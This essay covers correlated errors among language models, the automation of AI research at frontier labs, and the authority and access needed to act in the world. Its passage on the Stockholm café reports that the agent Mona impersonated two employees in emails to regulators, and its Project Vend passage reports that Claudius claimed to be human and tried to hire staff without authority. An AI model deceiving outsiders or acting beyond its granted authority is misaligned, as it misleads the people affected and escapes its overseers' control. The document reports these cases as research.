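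Suppose everyone knows that the old treatment cures half of patients, but nobody yet knows that a new one cures 55 per cent. In a trial with ten patients, the new treatment has about a one in four chance of curing fewer than half. If the whole community hears about a few such unlucky trials early on, everyone may return to the old treatment and stop collecting the data that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears only from two neighbours, the results spread slowly and somebody is likely to still be testing the new treatment. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups took longer to agree but were more often right. Hutchins's simulated networks had a similar weakness when they influenced one another too strongly.

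In 2017 Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed that this advantage appears only under narrow conditions, with few scientists, small trials and two treatments that are almost equally good. On easier problems, well-connected groups were about as reliable and agreed sooner. Where the advantage does exist, identical AI agents could benefit too, because the group stays open-minded as a result of its members having seen different evidence. A developer would only need to delay some of the messages between them.

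### What a hundred similar judges are worth

Groups often have to combine their members' judgements into one answer by averaging or voting. How much this helps depends on whether the members make *correlated errors*, meaning that they tend to be wrong on the same cases.

Each judge's error can be divided into a part that all the judges share and a part of their own. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses this division to describe the errors of language models. Let σ² be the variance of one judge's error, which is the average squared size of the error if it has no overall bias. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The shared part then has a variance of ρσ² and each judge's own part has (1 − ρ)σ². When n judges average their answers, their own parts partly cancel, because some are too high and others too low. The shared part stays the same however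 many judges there are. The variance of the average is therefore

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 100 judges' errors each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average error is 0.505σ². For two judges with uncorrelated errors it would be 0.5σ², so averaging all hundred reduces the variance about as much as averaging two independent judges.

| Correlation between errors | Ten judges are worth | A hundred judges are worth |
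|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When the correlation is high, adding more judges is almost useless, and it is much better to find judges who make different mistakes.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

People's errors are correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, these three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other questions.

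A much larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. However, test writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, so two students might also match more than a third of the time.

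Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The accuracy link may be partly because the questions a good model still gets wrong are the most misleading ones. Even so, it suggests that better models will not automatically be better at catching one another's mistakes.

This matters when one model marks another's work. In the same study, models used as judges gave less accurate models higher scores than they deserved, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been random. Some agreement is reasonable,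 since some applicants were unsuitable. But if 20 research funders screened proposals this way, research on an idea as unpopular as continental drift once was might get no funding.

Voting does little to solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority did not always choose it.

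On harder questions, sometimes no model has the answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed on 17 problems (5.2 per cent), so no method of choosing among their answers could be right more than 94.8 per cent of the time. The best single model scored 83.6 per cent. Errors in the answer key may explain some of the 17 failures, so the true share of problems that no model could solve may be a little lower.

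The correlations between pairs of models had predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2 per cent of the problems. Chen explains that such correlations do not determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models answer four questions. A different model is wrong on each of the first three questions, and all three are wrong on the fourth. Each model is then wrong on two questions, and each pair is wrong together on one. Those counts stay the same if a different pair is wrong on each of the first three questions and no model is wrong on the fourth, but in that case at least one model is right on every question.

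The format of a question also affects whether all the models fail on it. Chen found that at least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. Without the answer options, all the models failed on 10 of 79 such questions. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually pick the right answer, even by guessing, but open research problems have no list of options to pick from.

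### Copies of one model

These studies mostly compared different models. The best measurements for copies of the same model come from Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. Fifteen models answered 529 Fermi questions about 350 times each. Fermi questions ask for a rough estimate of something nobody is likely to have looked up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference.

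The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906 across the questions. Thirty copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, and averaging their answers typically reduced the error by 1.7 per cent. If the errors had been unrelated, with no bias on any question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent. The copies' answers varied from one attempt to the next, but on each question they were scattered around the same wrong number.

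Fortuna and Bertalanič tested small models with extended reasoning switched off, so the most capable systems might do better. Chen's results suggest that the improvement would be limited. In one test, repeated answers from a single strong model had an error correlation of 0.80, so any number of them could be worth no more than 1.25 independent answers. For different models of similar accuracy, the correlation was 0.42, which raises the limit to about 2.4.

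### The same river every time

On creative tasks, models can be too similar even if none of them is wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They described two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

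They also converted answers to 100 open-ended requests into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compared the lists. A score of 1 means two lists match completely, and answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82.

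Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, criticised the comparison with unrelated requests, because any two answers about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer about phone cases. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs reached that score two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remains under this fairer comparison. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test with 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared time to a river.

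People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they still do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that a language model had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett, whom Kim and colleagues cite, did compare models with people and found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

If scientists rely on the same few models for ideas, science might become narrower. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans looked for this effect in 41 million research papers (*Nature*, January 2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics they studied collectively was about 4.6 per cent narrower. Many of the papers that used AI relied on machine-learning tools that predate chatbots. A likely explanation is that AI attracts scientists to subjects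 with plenty of data, which a greater variety of models would not change. The comparison also does not rule out that the scientists who adopted AI already had narrower interests.

### Ways of making copies differ

Copies of one model can be made to give more varied answers, most easily by raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0, the spread of answers grew more than fourfold, but the accuracy of the averages changed by about 1 per cent at most. Randomness mainly increases the part of the error that averaging already removes.

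When copies could see one another's answers and revise their own, teams of five disagreed 93 per cent less after two rounds, but the shared part of their errors was practically unchanged. Copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much. Someone who saw only a team's final answers after a debate might mistake the agreement for confirmation.

Different instructions do somewhat better. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each of five models a different way to break down a question, and the team's error fell by 4.6 per cent. After they allowed for having tested six prompt changes, this result could have been chance. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The share of answers using the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 34 per cent under the best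 rewordings. The number of different ideas, weighted by how often each occurred, rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could also have been chance. Prompts seem to make a model use its less common ideas more often without clearly giving it new ones.

Further training changes a model more deeply, but versions trained from the same original may still resemble it. Kim and colleagues' data included a Llama model that can process images and a text-only Llama model related to the one it was built from. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. Models with the same base architecture also tended to make more similar errors. But nobody had trained these models to disagree, so the data do not show how different deliberate training could make them.

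The evidence is strongest for mixing model families. In Chen's tests, three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When Chen combined models of unequal quality, the majority vote usually did worse than the best member. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that teams mixing five similarly accurate models had 6.6 per cent less error than single-model teams built from those same models. Yet none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. A mixed team's error depended almost entirely on its members' average accuracy, and hardly at all on how much their mistakes differed.

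The variety available from different AI models is also limited. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 models that interpret images, from eight families, are together equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

### Separate evidence and answers that can be checked

Giving each copy different data should help most in fields where the main difficulty is noisy data and the model already knows how to interpret them. Suppose a hundred copies all estimate the effect of a drug from the same trial, so that their errors are nearly identical. If each copy gets its own trial instead, the errors that come from the luck of a particular trial will average out, but errors in how the model interprets trials will not. If luck accounts for half of the variance in the copies' errors, the correlation between those errors falls to 0.5 and the hundred copies are worth about two independent ones. If luck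 accounts for 90 per cent, they are worth about nine.

Copies are also more useful when somebody can check the answers, because the group then needs only one success. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of finding a proof each time it tries. A hundred independent attempts have a 99.4 per cent chance of producing at least one correct proof, which a computer can then identify. A majority vote would fail because most of the attempts would be wrong. But if the model always overlooks the idea the proof requires, adding more copies will not help.

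A person can improve a team of copies even if that person is less accurate than the model. Suppose the model's errors have a variance of 1, a person's have a variance of 2, and the two are unrelated. The best weighted average of their answers has a variance of 0.67. Adding a second copy whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first would reduce the variance only to 0.95. The second copy is the better addition only if the variance of the person's errors is more than 19 times the model's. The person's advantage also disappears if they ask the model before deciding on an answer.

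## What automating a frontier AI laboratory would require

Copies of a model need problems to work on, chips to run experiments on and somebody to act on the results, however well a developer varies the copies. Human researchers get these from a frontier AI laboratory, the company or division that trains the most capable models. How far AI could improve itself without people therefore depends on how much of the laboratory's work it could take over.

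Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work into more than sixty tasks, following the example of O\*NET, a database of the tasks in American jobs. The paper's tasks fall into six groups: deciding what to work on, designing it, building the code and datasets, running the training, analysing the results and communicating them. One idea may pass through all six several times before it reaches a customer.

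### One idea on its way to release

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn as much with less computing power if its training text were in a different order. The researcher writes a page explaining why, and a team leader decides whether to try it. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term "research taste" for the ability to make such choices well. It includes knowing which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Much of it is probably tacit knowledge.

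Next, an engineer runs a small experiment, changing the training code and training three small models with each order, each model ten times larger than the last. The new order saves 12 per cent of the computing power on the smallest model, 9 per cent on the next and 6 per cent on the largest. If that trend continues, the saving will disappear after two more tenfold increases in size, which may be about the size of the model the company wants to build. The result is correct for small models, and somebody has to judge whether a larger experiment is worth paying for.

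A larger test needs chips that other teams also want, so the team uses the graph of savings to argue for the test in a meeting. If the people who allocate computing power are persuaded, they schedule it. At Google DeepMind, AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop new Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

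If the idea survives, engineers combine it with other teams' improvements in one large training run. This usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and continues with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. People watch the run day and night. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a run on 10,000 chips will lose one about every four and a half hours. The team saves copies of the model so that it can restart from the last good one. Whoever is on watch also has to tell a broken chip from a bad batch of data or a harmless fluctuation in the graph.

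Evaluation can send the work back to an earlier stage. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have cyberattack abilities that the company's safety rules class as critical. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), researchers then had to move their work on Astra to more secure computing environments. If a model passes its safety review and managers decide to release it, other engineers write the code that serves it to users and keep the service running.

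As in the search for the top quark, nobody checks every step, and the finished model depends on many people's work having gone right. OpenAI says a failure at any point can hold up the whole loop. Some of what prevents failures is informal. One Anthropic employee described a "gift economy of small favors", in which asking a colleague to help get a script running created a little debt and a little mutual awareness. The employee added that Claude is faster and creates no debt, but that each request to it is a lost chance to work with somebody. At OpenAI, attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several teams held to help with experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Skipping these conversations saves time, but people also use them to learn who knows what.

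### What agents already do

The AI researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They expected the first gains to come in coding, and they did. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work.

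These figures measure how much agents do. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often they succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results. In October, agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of attempts to write code for running and serving models.

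OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise in the success rate does not measure ability alone. If researchers had learned to avoid giving agents hopeless tasks, the rate would have risen even with the same model. If they had started giving agents harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement.

Agents have also done whole research projects when somebody could score the result. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the problem of using a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of it in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves.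 But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Agents did much worse on questions without a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to investigate the central question of an unpublished paper. The paper's authors graded the work. In two trials, the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the question. Two papers are a small sample, and agents have been improving quickly. Still, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also concludes that AI cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from a separate test.

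Anthropic tried to measure judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human's choice 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human's move was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. Because the first set contained only moments when the human did badly, its scores don't show that the models' judgement matches the researchers', and the rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either figure.

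If people choose the problems and agents do the rest, a laboratory may have trouble replacing the people who choose. Anthropic's employees usually start by carrying out tasks that others have specified, then design their own approach to a goal, and only later decide which problems deserve attention. On the ships Hutchins studied, plotters could spot a bad bearing partly because they had once taken bearings themselves. Researchers who have never run an experiment may find it harder to see what is wrong with an agent's experiment.

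### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has set two thresholds as warnings of possible danger, one for how far AI automates its research and one for how far AI accelerates it. As of October 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch considered the laboratory well short of both. It noted that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the published description of that model, lists both as not reached.

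Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) describes this as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug the next generation of AI systems.

Both statements can be true, because AI can help researchers a great deal well before it reaches a level that the company treats as a warning. Kavukcuoglu also linked that help to a faster launch schedule, and a company can release models more often without their abilities growing any faster. Neither the model card nor the interview gives a figure for how much the research has sped up.

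### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a computation helps only as much as the rest allows. The same arithmetic lay behind MIRI's guess about researchers who think 1,000 times faster. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, so the whole project takes 28 days and is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could never be more than five times faster.

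| Share of time that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that part is ten times faster | Limit if it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

As Anthropic's staff produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

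Amdahl's law depends on the share of working time that is automated, which is easily confused with the share of tasks. Suppose a 40-hour project consists of ten tasks, eight that take an hour each and two that take 16 hours each. An AI system that does the eight short tasks has automated 80 per cent of the tasks but only 20 per cent of the time. If it does them ten times faster, the whole project is only about 1.2 times faster. Applying the law to a laboratory therefore requires knowing how its people spend their time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes this among the measures it proposes.

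OpenAI's 46 per cent is a success rate, so it is not a share of time either. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher has to do the whole task. With a 46 per cent success rate, the task takes an average of 20 minutes plus 54 per cent of three hours, or just under two hours, which makes the work about 1.5 times faster. With March's rate of 23 per cent, it would have been 1.1 times faster. In practice, a researcher may be able to rescue a failing attempt with a hint. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

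Researchers' estimates of how much agents help them vary greatly with the question asked. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees of its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company thought somewhat too high. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or 40 per cent of its staff. If a team's output fell in proportion to its computing power, losing 30 per cent would cancel out a gain of 43 per cent. A researcher who believed in a fourfold gain should have offered more, although the two surveys covered different companies and the second was hypothetical.

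### Changing the work instead of speeding it up

Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same, but an organisation can change the work. Suppose that half of the 20 slow days in the earlier example are spent reviewing code. If an automated reviewer clears the routine changes and passes only a tenth of the work to people, ten days of review become one. The project then takes 19 days, which makes it 5.3 times faster and exceeds the limit of five calculated for the original work.

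Some steps may disappear. Epoch AI suggests that AI researchers might not need to write memos summarising their results if they can communicate in other ways. People also start doing work they would never otherwise have attempted. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but counting it as four years saved would be misleading, because nobody was going to spend that long on it.

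A redesign can also remove a check that the laboratory needed. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed code change, and it calculated that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents, which the company's earlier checks had missed. But Claude now writes most of the code too, and models tend to accept mistakes they would have made themselves, so its review may add less safety than a slower review by a human.

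### Whether ideas or chips run out first

Even if agents did all the thinking, they would still need computing power to test their ideas. Some economists and AI researchers expect a shortage of chips to stop an intelligence explosion, because a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Others think better researchers would choose better experiments, learn more from small ones and make the training code more efficient, so the same chips could run more tests.

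Economists describe this disagreement with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let L be the amount of research labour and C the computing power for experiments, both equal to 1 today. If they matter equally at the start, a standard formula for research output is

output = (½Lʳ + ½Cʳ)^(1/r)

where r equals 1 − 1/σ and σ is the elasticity. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100 while computing power stays the same. If σ is ½, output only doubles, and no amount of extra labour can do better. If σ is 1, output rises tenfold (in this case the formula becomes the square root of L × C). If σ is 2, it rises thirtyfold. The forecast depends almost entirely on a number that nobody has measured well.

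In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research, using data on four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, each could replace the other fairly easily. When they accounted for useful experiments growing along with the best models, more labour achieved little without more chips. The data are too limited to show which model is right, and they include nothing like a hundredfold rise in labour with the chips held fixed, which is the case in dispute.

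Which model is right depends on whether small experiments can stand in for full-sized ones. In Anthropic's test, Claude made the code for training a small model about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Such gains would free chips for other experiments, though Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. But the agents' result on supervising stronger models did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which suggests that small experiments are not always enough. A laboratory that has to repeat every promising result at full size will need a great many chips, no matter how good its researchers are.

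OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power, so it is unclear how much agents contributed. When asked what they would sacrifice, the researchers said they would give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their chips, which suggests that computing power is already scarcer than people.

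### When safety decides the pace

A laboratory can also decide to wait even when its ideas and chips are ready. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

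Suppose a new model takes 24 weeks of research and training and six weeks of safety work. If AI makes research and training ten times faster and the safety work still takes six weeks, the total falls from 30 weeks to 8.4, again a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Safety work grows from a fifth of the schedule to most of it. The more a company automates its research, the more its pace depends on how long it is willing to spend on safety.

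Safety work can get faster too. OpenAI says an automated researcher could also work on alignment, and much of the engineering involved resembles what agents already do. But some of the time is spent convincing people that a model is safe, and an agent's report may not convince them if they are worried about the agent itself.

Delaying one large run does not stop the rest of the laboratory. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power going to that class of model fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, on the blog of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

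A company can shorten or skip a safety delay that it imposes on itself, but it can't train a model without chips. Anthropic wrote that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change which company was in front. Safety will therefore slow automated research only as far as the people in charge, or governments with power over them, insist on it.

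## Why acting in the world takes authority and access

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive could delay a training run by deciding to, while an outside researcher with better reasons for a delay could only have published them. Many actions similarly require authority or access, which an AI system does not gain just by becoming more intelligent. On the access reading of the argument that AI cannot outgrow human institutions by itself, the lack of authority and access would hold AI back.

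### What makes an act count

John Searle, the philosopher who devised the Chinese room, also developed a theory of institutions whose central formula is "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a plastic card with a photograph (X) counts as a driving licence (Y) if the right authority issued it under California law (C). *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange about the theory, lists driving licences, ownership and the powers of a Supreme Court judge among the things the theory is meant to explain.

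| Act | X: what somebody does | Y: what it counts as | C: what has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Writes a name under a contract | A company's agreement | The company authorised the signer |
| Licensing | Prints a certificate | Permission to drive | The printer works for the licensing authority |
| Prescribing | Writes down a drug and a dose | Permission for a pharmacist to supply it | The writer may prescribe |
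| Sentencing | Says "three years" | A prison term | The speaker is the judge in the case |
| Commanding | Says "left full rudder" | An order to the helm | The speaker is in charge of the ship's movements |

A language model with a printer and a loudspeaker could produce everything in the second column. Better reasoning might improve its choice of drug or prison sentence, but would not make the last column true. Searle argued in *Human Social Reality and Language* that institutional facts exist to create powers, and that these powers give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. A prison officer who thinks a three-year sentence is too long still has to lock the door, but nobody has to act if a law student in the public gallery calls out a fairer one.

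*Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* (2013) argues that Searle overestimated the role of language in institutions, but agrees that institutions depend on collective acceptance. Institutions can therefore change when people change what they accept. In January 2026, for example, Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor.

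### Starting a clinical trial

Suppose an AI system identifies a compound that might slow a kidney disease, and somebody wants to test it on patients in the United States.

| Step | Knowledge | Permission | Money | Trust | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the compound and design the trial | Yes | | | | |
| Test it on animals and manufacture the doses | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
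| Apply to the FDA | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Get an ethics board's approval | Yes | Yes | | Yes | |
| Sign up hospitals and doctors | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Recruit patients | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Give the drug and take blood samples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analyse the results | Yes | | | | |

Only the first and last steps can be done with knowledge alone. In 1960 Merrell could hand out thalidomide tablets to doctors without the FDA's permission. Today a company has to apply to the FDA before it tests a new drug on people, and wait 30 days in case the agency objects. An ethics board reviews the risks to patients and what the doctors will tell them. The doctor in charge at each hospital commits in writing to follow the plan and supervise the work, and every patient has to consent.

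An AI system could help with nearly all of this. It might write a clearer application or find a design that needs fewer patients. But the 30-day wait would remain, and doctors might still need a year to see how patients' kidneys respond.

### Standing, legitimacy and access

An actor has *legal standing* if the law treats its act as valid. It has *legitimacy* if the people affected accept its right to decide. It has *practical access* if it can carry out the act, physically or electronically. A thief with a stolen password has access to a bank account but no legal standing to use it. If a whole town thinks a judge is corrupt, the judge has legal standing but little legitimacy there.

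An AI agent in Stockholm has already obtained access without anyone settling what authority it has. The start-up Andon Labs put the agent, which it calls Mona, in charge of a café in spring 2026. Many Swedish services require BankID, an electronic identity that banks issue to individuals. In a blog post that Willison (2026) quotes, the company describes how Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit through a police website that didn't ask for BankID. The police sent back Mona's first application, which included a sketch of a street it had never seen, but a later version succeeded. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, the agent also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

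Willison objected that the police officers and suppliers who dealt with Mona's mistakes had not agreed to take part in an experiment. He thought a human should approve any message that affects outsiders. His objection is about legitimacy, and it would stand even if Swedish law allowed everything Mona did.

### An inventor, an author and a minister

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler has spent years testing whether the law will accept a machine as an inventor or author. He applied in many countries for patents on a food container and a flashing light, naming his AI system DABUS as the inventor. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be human, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2023. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office examines applications less closely.

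Thaler's copyright case concerned the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, which another of his systems made on its own, according to Bomboy (2026) in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The US Copyright Office refused to register it, an appeals court agreed, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, called this the end of the road, at least for now. Declining to hear an appeal does not endorse the ruling, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the Court could still consider the question in a later case. Another firm, Knobbe Martens, therefore goes too far in thinking that the refusal in effect applies the human-author rule across the country.

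Thaler also gave up the argument that he was the author himself. Someone who mainly wanted to own such a picture could have pointed to their own creative choices. The rulings restrict who can own what a machine produces, but they don't stop the machine from producing it, and they have little effect on a company that publishes a discovery without seeking a patent.

Scientific journals expect authors to answer for mistakes. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, ruled out chatbots as authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper's accuracy and integrity. Authors may use chatbots if they disclose it and accept that responsibility.

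Albania appeared to go much further in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an avatar called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, and Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* reports that observers saw the appointment as symbolic. The president approved the new cabinet without confirming that Diella legally counted as a minister, according to India TV. The avatar's speech to parliament a week later included the argument that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", as Semini (2025) reported in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*.

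Diella's title has brought it little visible power. Rama promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible", but Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, found that Diella was technically still a chatbot, with no public evidence that it made decisions on its own. By August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, and prosecutors were investigating the agency that built it. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that they accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group. Nobody had been indicted, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect contracts. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted the irony on the avatar's first anniversary in office. A week later Rama was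 still defending Diella at the United Nations as a way to make the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

Diella's more routine job, sealing documents, has had more practical effect. The Albanian government says that 36,000 documents issued through its website had carried Diella's digital seal by September 2025. In Searle's terms, the seal helps a computer file count as an official document, though the authority behind it is the state's. Whether the project is legitimate is a separate question. The Lowy Institute repeats a description of it as "avatar democracy", in which accountability becomes a performance, and adds that people in rural areas with poor internet access felt it had little to do with their lives.

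### A shop with an AI in charge

In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in 2025, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. In the second phase, which Anthropic described that December, newer models ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London and mostly stopped having loss-making weeks.

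Some of the improvement came from better models and tools, such as a record of what each item had cost. Anthropic also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and concluded that it had rediscovered why bureaucracy matters. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. Claudius gave about 80 per cent fewer discounts once it needed that agent's approval for financial decisions. But the chief executive granted requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled refunds. It was the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so giving it authority added little judgement.

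Claudius could research suppliers but not pay them, because Anthropic wanted a human to check each purchase. It also had no authority to employ people, but learned this only when somebody told it. After a report of shoplifting, it had tried to hire an employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. Both agents also agreed to fix the price of 400 pounds of onions for January, with one side paying the other if the market price differed. A 1958 US law bans this kind of contract. Knowing the law better would have prevented the onion mistake, but it would not have given Claudius the power to hire.

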